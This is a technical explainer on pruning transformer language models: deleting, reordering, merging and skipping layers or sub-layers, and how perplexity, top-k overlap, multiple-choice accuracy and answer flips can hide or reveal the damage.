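Two studies from 2024 had already found that models tolerate changes to the order of their layers. In *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024) took four GPT-2 and four Pythia models, deleted each layer in turn, and swapped each pair of neighbouring layers, all without retraining. They report that the models kept 72% to 95% of their original prediction accuracy. In the middle of the models, swapping two neighbours changed the predictions less than deleting one layer, even though both swapped layers received input unlike their training input. Lad and colleagues take this as evidence that some of the layers' work can happen in either order.

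The first and last layers were exceptions. Deleting or moving the first layer ruined the predictions in both families. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) had also removed layers one at a time and found that only the first was crucial. Lad and colleagues suggest that the first layer works as an extension of the embedding, preparing each token's vector for the later layers.

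Swapping the last two layers ruined Pythia's predictions but left GPT-2's largely intact. GPT-2 may tolerate such changes better because it was trained with dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network and so probably encourages redundancy. GPT-2's layers are also smaller, so deleting one removes less. The study doesn't separate these explanations.

In *Transformer Layers as Painters*, Sun, Pickett and colleagues (2024) changed a whole run of middle layers at once. They used Llama-2-7B and BERT-Large, an older model that analyses text instead of writing it. For Llama, they put the benchmarks on a common scale, where 0 is guessing and 1 is the intact model's score. From least to most damaging, the changes were:

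1. running the middle layers side by side on the same input, averaging their outputs, and repeating this three times
2. running them in random order
3. running them in reverse order
4. running them side by side once
5. skipping them
6. replacing all of them with copies of the centre layer.

So the layers still contributed something useful when they ran in the wrong order. Running them side by side was worse than reversing them, and part of the reason may be the averaging. If M layers each receive x, their average output is

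x + (1/M) × [f_1(x) + f_2(x) + … + f_M(x)]

which shrinks each layer's contribution to 1/M of its size. This could explain why repeating the step helped, and why the best number of repeats rose roughly in proportion to the number of layers. Sun and colleagues suggest another reason, that some layers contribute only once others have added the information they work on.

Copying the centre layer was by far the worst change, with scores quickly falling to the level of guessing. To find out why it was worse than skipping, Sun and colleagues compared the residual stream under both changes. Skipping five middle layers left the pattern of similarity between layers largely unchanged from the intact model. When the centre layer was repeated instead, the stream drifted further at each step, and its variance rose sharply in the last two layers. A layer that adds (1, 0) in one run might add about (5,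 0) over five, which is far from the input the later layers received in training. In GPT-2-Medium, a single repeat did little more harm than a deletion, so the harm seems to grow with the number of copies.

### One representation, many functions

Middle layers don't all do the same thing, even if they can work on each other's output in almost any order. If they did, replacing them with copies of the centre layer would have worked.

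A shared representation means only that the layers use the stream's numbers in the same way. Suppose the first number records whether a sentence's subject is plural, and the second whether the sentence is in the past tense. If one layer sets the first number and another sets the second, each can work on the other's output, in either order, because both follow the same convention. But two copies of the first layer would set the first number twice and leave the second unset.

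The transformer's design encourages such a convention, because every layer adds to the same vector. Sun and colleagues measured the cosine similarity between this vector's values at different depths and found one large group of similar layers in the middle, with smaller groups at the start and end. High similarity alone is weak evidence, since most of the vector's contents carry forward from layer to layer anyway. The groups are stronger evidence because they lined up with the results of skipping and swapping single layers, which did little harm in the middle and much more near the ends.

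How much layer order matters depends on the task and the model. Running Llama-2-7B's middle layers in parallel caused a gradual decline on every benchmark except GSM8K, the set of written maths problems. In one example, the altered model set up the right multiplication but gave three times 16.50 as 50.50. Mistral-7B behaved much like Llama-2-7B, while Pythia-6.9B was less robust, especially to changes in order.

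### Why averaged weights fail

Averaging the weights of two layers can damage a model even when the layers can replace each other. Garcia averaged layers 4 and 5 of GPT-2-Medium, the closest pair by replacement distance, and used the resulting layer in place of both. The KL divergence from the original predictions was 1.85, about 51 times the replacement distance of 0.036. In a separate test of merging by averaging, combining the same two layers raised perplexity by 677%. This is only one pair in one small model, but there is a general reason to expect averaging to cause damage.

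An MLP computes a set of numbers, called hidden units, between its two matrix multiplications. Suppose layer P has two hidden units. The first reads the first number in the stream and adds its value back to that number, and the second does the same for the second number. Layer Q computes the same function with its hidden units in the opposite order. Given (2, 0), both layers add (2, 0).

If we average their weights, each hidden unit reads half of each number, so its value is 1, and it writes half of that value to both places. The averaged layer therefore adds (1, 1). It would also add (1, 1) if the input were (0, 2), although both original layers add different values for the two inputs.

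Wang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Layer as Puzzle Pieces*, give a similar explanation. The residual stream keeps its numbers in the same order from layer to layer, but nothing lines up the hidden units of one MLP with those of another. They tested this on a Llama-2-7B cut to 23 layers, merging layers 19 and 20 in different proportions. Perplexity was worse when they averaged the attention weights, the MLP weights or both than when they kept layer 20 and deleted layer 19.

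### Merging by keeping whole channels

Most merging methods pick a group of neighbouring layers, combine their weights into one layer, replace the group with that layer, and repeat until the model is small enough. The methods differ mainly in how they combine the weights.

LaCo, short for layer collapse, merges a group of layers by starting with the shallowest layer's weights and adding the differences between them and the later layers' weights. Garcia's test used plain averaging instead. MKA uses manifold learning, a family of techniques for finding simpler structure in complex data, to help choose which layers to fuse, then takes a weighted sum of their weights. Both LaCo and MKA add together weights that occupy the same position in different layers, even if those weights serve unrelated functions.

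Wang, Shen and colleagues propose CoMe, a method that selects channels of weights from each layer and places them side by side. A channel is one column of a weight matrix and holds all the weights that multiply a single input number. In an MLP's second matrix, each channel corresponds to one hidden unit.

1. **Score the channels.** A channel's importance is the average size of the output change if its input x_i were set to zero:

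   s_i = average of |x_i| × (sum of the absolute values of the weights in column i)

2. **Choose the layers.** CoMe measures Block Influence across each whole group of neighbouring layers and picks the group with the lowest result. By default, a group is two layers.

3. **Divide the space.** Each layer t in the group gets a share of the merged layer's channels based on its Block Influence:

   r_t = BI_t^p / (sum of BI_i^p over the layers in the group)

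If the two layers have Block Influences of 0.03 and 0.01, their shares are 75% and 25% when p is 1, and 90% and 10% when p is 2. As p grows without limit, the first layer's share approaches 100%, which in the limit is the same as deleting the second layer.

4. **Join the channels.** CoMe takes the highest-scoring channels from each layer and joins them into a layer of the original width. It then returns to the first step.

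In the example with layers P and Q, CoMe could keep the first hidden unit of each. Together, these units read and write both numbers, so the merged layer would still add (2, 0) when given (2, 0). Unlike averaging, selection doesn't mix unrelated hidden units.

Wang, Shen and colleagues tested whether merging itself helps. They removed about 30% of Llama-2-7B's parameters with each method, then repeated the process without merging, keeping one layer from each group and deleting the rest. The intact model averages 62.1% on seven multiple-choice tests and has a perplexity of 5.5 on Wikipedia text.

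| Method | Accuracy with merging | Accuracy without | Perplexity with merging | Perplexity without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LaCo | 44.7% | 45.1% | 42.7 | 21.2 |
| MKA | 46.4% | 46.2% | 455.3 | 454.7 |
| CoMe | 48.2% | 46.1% | 16.5 | 21.3 |

LaCo's merging step doubled perplexity and slightly lowered accuracy. MKA's merging step made almost no difference, so MKA's results come almost entirely from its choice of layers. Only CoMe's merging step clearly beat deletion.

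Deleting one of two layers keeps every channel in the other, including the least useful ones. CoMe merges the two layers, keeping the strong channels from each and discarding the weak ones. But the merged layer runs only once, so channels from the second layer no longer receive the first layer's output. A merged MLP that kept every hidden unit from both layers would add f_1(x) + f_2(x), as if the two MLPs had run in parallel. CoMe keeps only half of those units. It can therefore beat deletion when the second layer depends little on the first and the discarded channels matter little.

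The advantage of merging is also easily lost. Merging more than two layers at a time lowered average accuracy by over 3%, and with fewer than eight calibration texts the merged model had worse perplexity than one made by deletion alone. The gain varied by test, and on MMLU merging lowered the score from 26.7% to 25.5%, although both scores are close to guessing.

### Removing only attention or only the MLP

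Deleting a whole layer removes an attention sub-layer and an MLP sub-layer, which do different work. In *Uncovering the Redundancy in Transformers via a Unified Study of Layer Dropping*, He, Sun and colleagues (2026) removed attention sub-layers, MLP sub-layers and whole layers separately. Removing half of Llama-3-70B's attention sub-layers reduced its performance by only 1.8%, while removing MLP sub-layers was catastrophic. An earlier version of the study, *What Matters in Transformers?* (2024), gives detailed results for other models. The researchers calculated Block Influence for each sub-layer, then removed the lowest-scoring ones without retraining. The table shows average scores on eight tasks, mostly multiple-choice, after eight removals.

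| Model | Intact | Without 8 attention sub-layers | Without 8 MLP sub-layers | Without 8 whole layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B (32 layers) | 70.3 | 69.8 | 53.4 | 58.6 |
| Llama-2-13B (40 layers) | 68.2 | 68.1 | 61.9 | 60.7 |
| Llama-2-70B (80 layers) | 73.9 | 73.7 | 72.5 | 67.7 |

Attention was the safest to remove in all three models, but the models differed in whether MLPs or whole layers were the next safest. Mistral-7B did better without eight whole layers than without eight MLPs, even though removing a whole layer also removes its attention. He and colleagues ranked MLPs and whole layers separately, so the eight MLPs may not have come from the same eight layers.

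Models also tolerate losing only some of their attention sub-layers. Removing 12 of Llama-3-8B's 32 lowered its MMLU score slightly, from 65.5 to 63.9, but removing 16 lowered it to 38.2.

Counting the sub-layers removed also makes attention look easier to remove, because MLPs are much larger. *Making Large Language Models Efficient Dense Retrievers* (Lei, He and colleagues, 2025) reports that MLPs hold 77.8% of Mistral-7B's parameters. Removing 12 of Mistral's attention sub-layers takes out roughly half a billion parameters and leaves an average score of 67.3, while removing four MLPs takes out about 0.7 billion and leaves 66.9. The two options are about equally good for making the file smaller, but removing attention is better for speed, because He and colleagues measured a 40% speed-up from removing the attention sub-layers and 3% from removing the MLPs.

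In the 2026 version of their study, He and colleagues give three reasons why removing attention hurts performance so little: each token attends to few others, the tokens' vectors have already become similar, and attention's output is small compared with the residual stream. They also found the redundancy in models with random weights, so some of it comes from the architecture rather than training.

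However, the order reverses when the model is trained for a different task. Lei and colleagues applied the same removal method to E5-Mistral, a version of Mistral-7B trained as a dense retriever. A dense retriever turns each query or document into a single vector, so that a search engine can find documents whose vectors are close to the query's. Without retraining the model, they measured how well it ranked documents on 13 search datasets, using a score where higher is better.

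| Sub-layers removed from E5-Mistral | 8 removed | 16 removed |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | 54.3 | 2.7 |
| MLP | 57.2 | 24.7 |
| Whole layers | 23.8 | 12.9 |

The intact model scores 59.1. Removing the MLPs from eight layers did less harm than removing the attention, and removing only the attention from 16 layers did more harm than removing the whole layers. Lei and colleagues argue that nearby words are often enough to predict the next token, whereas a retriever has to gather the meaning of a whole text into one vector. Attention is the only part of a layer that moves information between tokens, so a retriever depends on it more than a next-token predictor does.

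The difference remained when they removed the sub-layers before training the model for search. Mistral-7B then scored 55.3 without 16 MLPs and 53.7 without 16 attention sub-layers, compared with 56.1 for the full model. They report the same trend in five other models, including Llama-3-8B and three sizes of Qwen2.5.

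## Removing several layers at once, and skipping layers per token

Most of the scores described so far rate layers one at a time, but researchers use them to choose seven, nine or even forty layers to remove together. This works only if removing a layer does the same damage regardless of which other layers are missing, which is usually not true.

### Why the damage doesn't add up

Kim and colleagues measure the damage from removing a set of layers S as the increase in loss on a chosen dataset:

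D(S) = loss without the layers in S − loss of the intact model

If damage simply added up, D(S_1 and S_2 together) would equal D(S_1) + D(S_2) for any two sets with no layer in common. To see why it generally doesn't, take two neighbouring layers again, with x entering the first. Removing both takes f_1(x) + f_2(x + f_1(x)) out of the stream. Removing only layer 2 takes out f_2(x + f_1(x)). Removing only layer 1 takes out f_1(x) and also changes layer 2's contribution from f_2(x + f_1(x)) to f_2(x). The joint change minus the sum of the two separate changes comes to

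f_2(x) − f_2(x + f_1(x))

which is zero only if layer 2 adds the same vector whether or not layer 1 has run.

Even then, the losses may not add up, because loss isn't proportional to the numbers in the stream. Suppose a model is choosing between two tokens, and its logit for the right one is higher by z. Its loss is then log(1 + e^(−z)). Suppose also that two layers each add 4 to z, and nothing else affects it.

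| Layers removed | Margin | Loss | D(S) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8 | 0.0003 | |
| Layer 1 | 4 | 0.018 | 0.018 |
| Layer 2 | 4 | 0.018 | 0.018 |
| Both | 0 | 0.693 | 0.693 |

Removing either layer alone does almost no damage, because the other one is enough. Removing both does about 19 times as much damage as the two separate removals added together, and the model then performs no better than chance. Testing one layer at a time would make both look safe to remove.

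Adding up the damage from removing each layer alone can also overestimate the damage from removing them together. If layer 2 only amplifies a signal from layer 1, removing either layer destroys the signal, and removing the other as well does little further damage.

Garcia found that removing three layers together from GPT-2-Medium did slightly more damage than their separate effects would predict. Removing layers 5, 13 and 15 separately raised perplexity by 5.1%, 6.5% and 5.4%. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, so if the increases in loss were additive, perplexity would rise by 18.0%. Removing all three layers together raised it by 22.3%.

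### Rescoring after each removal

A one-shot ranking scores every layer in the intact model and removes the lowest-scoring ones together. Song and colleagues instead use a greedy procedure, SLEB, which removes the layer whose absence does the least damage, scores the remaining layers again in the shortened model, and repeats. Removing seven of 32 layers this way requires 203 removal tests, compared with 32 for a one-shot ranking.

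The two procedures can select very different layers. In OPT-6.7B, the one-shot ranking selected layers 3 to 8 and 10, an almost unbroken run. With rescoring, Song and colleagues removed layers 6, 7, 3, 24, 18, 30 and 11, in that order, and perplexity rose much less. According to them, each of the early layers matters little on its own, but removing a continuous run of them does serious damage.

In GPT-2-Medium, layers 2 and 3 looked the least important when considered individually. Removing layer 3 raised perplexity by 5.3%, but removing both raised it by 63.2%. This would be expected if each layer can compensate for the loss of the other, although Garcia did not test what each contributes. With rescoring, the second layer chosen for removal was layer 14 instead.

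| Layers removed from GPT-2-Medium | Rise in perplexity, one-shot | Rise in perplexity, rescored |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.3% | 5.3% |
| 2 | 63.2% | 11.7% |
| 3 | 325.6% | 18.9% |
| 5 | 752.6% | 43.0% |

Rescoring doesn't guarantee the best set, because the procedure never puts a layer back. In Qwen3-8B, the procedure removed layer 17 and then layer 18, raising perplexity by 7.3%. Removing layers 15 and 20 raised it by only 3.7%, so removing layer 17 first ruled out that better pair.

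Rescoring also doesn't always help. When Kim and colleagues removed seven layers from Llama-3-8B, average perplexity on three text collections was 19.4 with one-shot ranking and 19.9 with rescoring. On Qwen3-8B, however, rescoring lowered average perplexity from 25.4 to 23.1.

### When later layers compensate

In the example with two tokens, removing one layer doesn't change how much the other contributes. But a layer might contribute more when another is missing, which researchers call self-repair. They study it by ablating part of a model, which means replacing that part's output while the rest runs as usual.

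*The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) studied a 7-billion-parameter model from DeepMind's Chinchilla family, using prompts that ask for a fact, such as which sport someone plays. They measured each sub-layer's direct effect, meaning how much its own output raises the logit of the model's preferred token. They then replaced that output with the sub-layer's output on a different prompt and measured how far the logit fell. For most prompts and layers, the fall was smaller than the direct effect, although it should have been at least as large, since replacing the output could also disrupt later layers.

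In one example, ablating the attention sub-layer of layer 18 caused the attention sub-layer of layer 20 to contribute more. Some late MLPs, which normally lower the preferred token's logit, also lowered it less. This compensation was only partial on average, and it can't have come from training with parts missing, because DeepMind had trained the model without dropout.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, looked for the same effect in single attention heads, the units that run in parallel inside an attention sub-layer. They define its size as:

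self-repair = change in the right token's logit − change in the head's direct effect

In their example, a head directly adds 0.5 to the logit, but ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2. The self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3, so the rest of the model compensates for 60% of the head's direct contribution.

They found self-repair in many later heads across several model families, but its size followed no simple rule. For a single head, self-repair ranged from almost nothing on some tokens to more than the head's whole effect on others, where ablating the head improved the prediction.

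Part of the repair doesn't require any later layer to respond. The final normalisation divides the residual stream by a number proportional to its length. Ablating a head usually makes the stream shorter, so the normalisation divides by a smaller number and everything left in the stream counts for more. If S and S′ are the divisors before and after the ablation, then for a head whose output goes straight to the final normalisation:

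change in logit = (S/S′ − 1) × original logit + (S/S′) × change in direct effect

Suppose the original logit is 10, the head contributes 0.5 of it, and S/S′ is 1.02. The logit then changes by 0.20 − 0.51 = −0.31 instead of −0.5, so a 2% change in scale offsets more than a third of the loss. Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalisation could account for about 30% of the self-repair they measured.

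Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, dispute the idea that the rest of the compensation comes from a backup switching on. They studied how four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters each judge statements true or false. In each model, one or two neurons (hidden units in an MLP) accounted for just over half of the verdict. Ahmad and colleagues weakened the signal from these neurons in steps, rather than simply ablating them, and measured how later parts of the model responded.

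As the signal weakened, the later components' contributions changed roughly in a straight line. If a component were a backup that switched on, its contribution would have stayed level at first and risen once the signal was weak enough. Of the 81 later components tested, 68 responded reliably. Of those, 52 opposed the main signal even in the intact model, and they opposed it less as it weakened. In this experiment, normalisation explained at most 4.5% of the response.

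Suppose layer A adds 5 to the margin, and layer B then subtracts three-fifths of whatever A added. Deleting A lowers the margin by only 2, because B then has nothing to subtract. If B were a backup instead, it would add something new once A was gone. Removing both layers can distinguish these cases, because with A already gone, deleting B lowers the margin further only if B is a backup.

In either case, the deletion does less damage than the layer's contribution would suggest, so a harmless deletion doesn't show that the layer contributed nothing. It is less clear how much this happens when researchers delete whole layers, because these experiments altered smaller parts of the model, often on narrow tasks.

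### Spaced layers or one block

If neighbouring layers can compensate for each other, it might be safer to remove layers that are spaced apart. Fan, Grave and Joulin (2019), in *Reducing Transformer Depth on Demand with Structured Dropout*, found this in a 16-layer language model trained with LayerDrop, which skipped each layer at random 20% of the time during training. They removed eight layers without retraining. Removing every other layer worked well, with a perplexity of 20.78, and searching for a better set of eight brought only marginal gains. Removing consecutive layers was harmful, especially the first or last half of the model.

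Gromov and colleagues' 2024 success on MMLU, however, came from removing one unbroken block of layers. This doesn't strictly contradict Fan and colleagues' finding. Fan and colleagues compared spaced removal with consecutive removal, whereas the 2024 result shows only that removing a block can work on one test. Spaced removal might have worked even better. The studies also differ in training, depth and the outcome measured, any of which could matter.

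LayerDrop probably favours spaced removal. During training, a layer ran without the one before it about a fifth of the time, but without all eight layers before it fewer than three times in a million. Removing every other layer therefore creates only gaps that were common in training, while removing half the model in one block creates a gap that was very rare. LayerDrop also helps explain why half the layers could be removed at all, since Fan and colleagues found that similar models trained without it performed poorly after pruning.

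But LayerDrop can't be the whole explanation, because ordinary models show both patterns. Garcia removed five layers from each of two such models, using the same kind of score to choose either spaced or clustered layers. In GPT-2-Medium, which has 24 layers, perplexity rose by 56.7% with spaced removal and 70.8% with clustered removal. It rose less, by 45.5%, when the layers were picked at random but kept well apart. In Qwen3-8B, which has 36 layers, clustered removal raised perplexity by 45.4%, less than the 55.1% for spaced removal.

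Depth might explain this reversal. Garcia suggests that Qwen3-8B has a wider zone of similar layers, so removing several neighbouring layers doesn't exhaust it. However, the two models also differ in size, design and training data. OPT-6.7B has 32 layers, nearly as many as Qwen3-8B, yet Song and colleagues found that removing a growing block of consecutive layers raised its perplexity significantly, even when they tried every possible position for the block.

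The choice of metric explains more of the apparent conflict. In 2019, Fan and colleagues judged their language model by perplexity, while the best-known result for block removal is an MMLU score. Men and colleagues found with Llama-2-7B that perplexity can rise fivefold while MMLU barely changes, so removing a block could look safe on MMLU but harmful by perplexity.

Even on perplexity, though, removing consecutive layers is sometimes reasonable. When Kim and colleagues chose layers to remove from Llama-3-8B to minimise perplexity, the removals clustered in two runs, layers 9 to 12 and 22 to 26. The repair that Su and colleagues tested can also make it better to remove a single block of consecutive layers.

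### Skipping a layer for some tokens

All of these experiments remove a layer for every token. Skipping keeps the layer in the model but bypasses it for some tokens, so it saves computation but not memory. It is also hard to run efficiently when tokens processed together use different layers.

The simplest way to skip layers per token is early exit, in which a token stops at some layer and skips the rest. Song and colleagues estimated that even with a perfect rule for when to stop, the model would run about 90% of the layers, because its final choice of token usually appears only near the end of the stack.

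A more flexible approach adds a router, a small trained component that selects which tokens a sub-layer will process. In Liu, Sui and colleagues' *ElastiFormer* (2024), each router multiplies a token's vector by a learned vector to get a score. During training, only the k highest-scoring tokens in a text go through the sub-layer. The model scales the sub-layer's output for each of these tokens by a weight based on the token's score, then adds the result to the stream. The other tokens skip the sub-layer and stay unchanged.

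This ranking isn't possible while the model is generating text, because it would have to include tokens that don't exist yet. Liu and colleagues therefore also train each router to predict, from a token's score alone, whether the token would be in the top k. They keep the original model's weights frozen and train the routers on about 7,500 problems from GSM8K to keep the next-token probabilities close to the original model's.

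In Phi-3.5-mini, a small model from Microsoft, the routers could skip the MLPs for about 20% of tokens without raising the loss above the original model's. When they skipped attention, the loss stayed above the original model's even if they skipped few tokens. This is probably because other tokens can't attend to a token that skips attention in that sub-layer, and the router's only input is that token's vector, which doesn't show how much the others will need it.

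Liu and colleagues overcame this in another small model, Gemma-2-2B, by adding LoRA weights, small trainable matrices that adjust the model's frozen weights. With the smallest possible LoRA matrices, they skipped attention for about 20% of tokens and roughly matched the original loss. With larger ones, the loss fell below the original.

That improvement is not evidence that skipping helps, because the model that skipped layers also had extra LoRA training, which the original model lacked. A fair test would add the same LoRA weights to the full model and train them in the same way. Garcia ran this kind of control for layer deletion in Qwen3-8B. After LoRA training, the model with one layer missing had a perplexity of 17.6, well below the intact model's original 23.5. But the same training lowered the intact model's perplexity to 17.3, so the shortened model was still slightly worse.

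The MLP result is cleaner, because the routers add only about 0.003% to the number of parameters and nothing else changes. But the routers were trained only on maths problems, so the saving may not carry over to other text. Liu and colleagues also say their method far outperforms fixed pruning, but the fixed pruning in their language-model tests removed randomly chosen heads and MLPs, which would be easier to beat than removing a carefully chosen fixed set.

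How much can be skipped also depends on which layers have routers. In a vision model with routers on every MLP, each MLP had to process about 80% of the image patches to keep the output close to the original. With routers on every second layer, the MLPs in those layers had to process only 10%. The other MLPs still processed every patch, so the average was 55%, a much larger saving. As with LayerDrop, leaving an intact layer between the altered ones helped.

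### Needed by few tokens, but still needed

Skipping layers per token can save work even when no layer is safe to delete. If a ten-layer model processes 100 tokens and each layer matters for only 20 of them, the average token needs two layers, so a perfect router could skip 80% of the work. But deleting any one layer would harm 20 of the tokens.

Real models are not known to be this extreme, and the routers in Phi-3.5-mini skipped far less. But there is some evidence for the general idea. Rushing and Nanda found that each attention head has a large direct effect on only a small share of tokens, so they measured self-repair on the top 2% of tokens for each head. This does not show that the other tokens could skip the whole layer.

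Averages can hide this kind of specialisation. Suppose deleting a layer raises the loss by 2 on one token in every hundred and changes nothing else. The average loss rises by 0.02 and perplexity by only 2%, less than for any single-layer deletion reported above. But the probability the model assigns to each affected token falls to about a seventh of what it was.

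## Perplexity, top-k overlap and multiple-choice accuracy

Perplexity can hide serious damage to a few tokens, but multiple-choice accuracy may not reflect damage to nearly all of them, because it depends only on which of the supplied answers the model ranks highest. Most of the evidence that layers are redundant comes from multiple-choice tests, so it could miss this widespread damage.

### How multiple-choice scoring works

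In most pruning studies, a model taking a multiple-choice test doesn't write anything. The testing software gives it the question and looks up the probability of each supplied answer. On MMLU the answers have letters, so the software usually compares the probabilities of A, B, C and D as the next token. On HellaSwag and PIQA the answers are phrases, so it has to score several tokens. *The CompMath-MCQ Dataset* (2026) gives the usual formula, which adds up the log-probabilities of an answer's tokens:

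score(answer) = log p(token 1 | question) + log p(token 2 | question, token 1) + …

The highest-scoring answer counts as the model's choice. Every extra token lowers the sum of log-probabilities, so the software often divides the sum by the answer's length, which can change which answer is chosen. For example, an answer of two tokens, each with a probability of 0.3, has a higher sum than an answer of four tokens, each with a probability of 0.5 (−2.41 versus −2.77), but a lower average (−1.20 versus −0.69).

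Now suppose that removing some layers changes a model's next-token probabilities on one question, where the correct answer is B:

| Next token | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| B (correct) | 0.60 | 0.04 |
| A | 0.20 | 0.03 |
| C | 0.12 | 0.02 |
| D | 0.06 | 0.01 |
| All other tokens together | 0.02 | 0.90 |

The software marks the model right both before and after the removal, because B is still more probable than A, C and D. But the loss on the correct token rises from 0.51 to 3.22 nats (the unit of loss with natural logarithms). Greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable token in the whole vocabulary, would print B before the removal. Afterwards, it would print something else if any token outside the four letters had a probability above 0.04.

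Conversely, accuracy can change while the loss stays the same. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024) gives the example of a correct answer with a probability of 0.4. If the three wrong answers have 0.2 each, the model is right. If one wrong answer has the remaining 0.6, the model is wrong. The loss on the correct answer is 0.92 nats in both cases.

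### How errors cancel in perplexity

Perplexity depends on the average loss, so an improvement on one token can cancel a decline on another. A model that gives two tokens in the text probabilities of 0.4 each has a perplexity of 2.5 on them, and so does a model that gives them 0.2 and 0.8.

*Accuracy is Not All You Need* (Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues, 2024) examines models compressed by quantisation, which stores the weights at lower precision. In Llama-2-13B, quantisation changed the log-probabilities of individual tokens by amounts roughly symmetric around zero, so many of the changes cancelled in the average.

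They also added random noise to the log-probabilities of Llama-2-13B-chat. With the strongest noise, the share of real tokens that matched the model's top choice fell from 61.3% to 21.5%, while perplexity stayed at 5.70. The unchanged perplexity is probably an artefact, because the noisy log-probabilities no longer correspond to probabilities that add up to one. Rescaling them to fix this would raise the average loss by about as much as the KL divergence, 5.67 nats, and push perplexity above 1,000. Errors can cancel in perplexity, but errors this large would normally raise it.

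Perplexity on ordinary text may be a poor guide to a particular skill. *The Perplexity Trap*, a blog post from January 2026, reports the effects of removing each layer of Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B in turn. The rank correlation between the rise in perplexity and the loss of accuracy on GSM8K was −0.08 for Llama and 0.07 for Mistral. Removing layer 11 of the Llama model raised perplexity on Wikipedia text less than removing any other layer, from 15.31 to 16.05, but GSM8K accuracy fell from 48% to 22%. Removing any one of the four layers with the next-smallest rises in perplexity lowered accuracy by 17 to 28 points.

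The author used only 100 questions, so each score has a standard error of about five points. This error makes the exact order of the layers unreliable and pulls the correlation towards zero, but it is unlikely to have produced a fall of 26 points.

Perplexity can improve while a model becomes much less useful. *Half the Experts, All the Code* (2026) describes a Qwen model whose MLPs are made up of many smaller networks, called experts, only a few of which process each token. Removing a random half of the experts improved perplexity on code from 5.38 to 4.82, but the share of programming problems solved at the first attempt fell by 57.9 percentage points. Removing experts is different from deleting layers, but studies of both use perplexity.

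### Top-k overlap with the original model

Perplexity compares a model with a text, and accuracy compares it with an answer key. Top-k overlap compares it with the model it came from. At each position in a text, both models see the same preceding tokens, and the overlap is the share of their k most probable next tokens that they have in common:

overlap_k = (number of tokens in both top-k lists) / k

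If the original model's top five tokens are "Paris", "the", "France", "Lyon" and "a", and the shortened model's top five include three of these, the top-5 overlap is 0.6. With k = 1, the overlap at each position is either 1 or 0, and its average, the top-1 agreement, is the fraction of positions where both models rank the same token first.

The measure does not account for the order within the two lists or the size of the probabilities. In the table above, top-1 agreement is unaffected if B still has the highest probability in the vocabulary, even though its probability has fallen from 0.60 to 0.04. The measure also does not account for which model is right. Perplexity can improve when a model changes, but top-1 agreement with the original starts at 100% and can only fall.

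Liu and colleagues plotted loss and top-1 agreement together as they skipped randomly chosen MLPs or attention heads in Gemma-2-2B, using maths problems from GSM8K and programming problems from HumanEval. When they skipped only a few, small changes in loss went with small changes in the model's top choices. As they skipped more, performance deteriorated faster for MLPs than for heads, and the pattern differed between maths and code.

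Felicio (2026), in *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models*, measured how closely top-1 agreement follows other distances between models. The study covers 802 altered copies of 19 models. Most of the alterations were quantisation or the removal of individual weights, but some copies had whole layers missing. The best guide was total variation, the amount of probability that moves from some tokens to others:

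TV = ½ × sum over all tokens of |p − q|

In the table above it is about 0.88. Across the altered copies, the share of positions where the top token changed was typically 1.05 times the average total variation.

KL divergence was harder to interpret. For a given model and text, the share of changed choices grew roughly with the square root of the KL divergence, but the multiplier varied from 0.13 to 0.57 between models and texts. An average KL divergence of 0.04 could therefore mean that the top choice changed at about 3% of positions or at 11%. Much of this variation arises because a few tokens sometimes account for most of the divergence, yet each counts as at most one changed choice however far its probabilities move. KL divergence almost always ranked the altered copies correctly within one model and text, but comparing KL figures from different papers is riskier.

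Even an exact count of changed token choices doesn't show how much the changes affect accuracy. Felicio compared two ways of removing weights from Gemma-3-4B that had the same KL divergence on GSM8K and changed nearly the same share of tokens. One lowered accuracy by 33.3 points, and the other raised it by 4.8.

### Answers that change while the score doesn't

Accuracy can stay the same while individual answers change, as long as right and wrong answers trade places. Dutta and colleagues call these changes flips. If an altered model loses some answers that the original got right and gains others that it got wrong, then

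change in accuracy = (gained − lost) / number of questions

flips = (gained + lost) / number of questions

An 8-bit version of Yi-6B-chat had exactly the same MMLU accuracy as the original, but 3.6% of its answers had flipped. On GSM8K, an 8-bit version of Cohere's Command R+ also matched the original's score of 69.5%, with 12.4% of answers flipped.

The figures Dutta and colleagues give for a 4-bit version of Llama-2-7B-chat make it possible to follow the answers in more detail. For every 1,000 MMLU questions, they work out as follows:

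| | Right afterwards | Wrong afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Right before (472) | 411 | 61 |
| Wrong before (528) | 46 | 482 |

Accuracy fell by only 1.5 points, from 47.2% to 45.7%, but 107 answers flipped between right and wrong. Another 60 changed from one wrong option to another.

*Are We Evaluating VLM Token Pruning Right?* (2026), a study of models that process images and text, recommends reporting the share of originally correct answers that stay correct. Here that is 411 out of 472, or 87%. Dividing the new accuracy by the old gives 97%, because 46 newly correct answers offset most of the 61 that were lost.

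The gains and losses nearly balance, even though a wrong answer has only one way to become right and a right answer has three ways to become wrong. Dutta and colleagues explain this by the gap in probability between the model's first and second choices. In Llama-2-7B-chat, the gap averaged 0.72 when the model was right and 0.49 when it was wrong, so a small disturbance was more likely to change a wrong answer. In the 4-bit version, 20% of the wrong answers changed, compared with 13% of the right ones. When a wrong answer changed, it became right 43% of the time, more often than the one in three expected from a random choice among the other options.

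Felicio proves that the top choice can change only if the total variation is at least half its lead, so overturning a lead of 0.4 requires moving at least 0.2 of the probability.

Removing layers also causes flips. As Dutta and colleagues removed more of the last layers of Llama-2-13B, flips on MMLU rose almost linearly while accuracy barely changed. This is direct evidence that removed layers can affect a model's answers even when accuracy stays flat.

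Men and colleagues didn't count flips, but their results for a quantised Llama-2-7B imply them:

| Layers removed | Perplexity | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8.03 | 43.17 |
| 1 | 8.37 | 42.88 |
| 3 | 9.44 | 42.31 |
| 4 | 10.24 | 41.62 |
| 5 | 11.42 | 43.17 |

Perplexity rose with each layer removed. Removing four layers lowered the MMLU score by 1.55 points, but removing a fifth returned it to exactly its original value, so the fifth removal must have turned some wrong answers into right ones.

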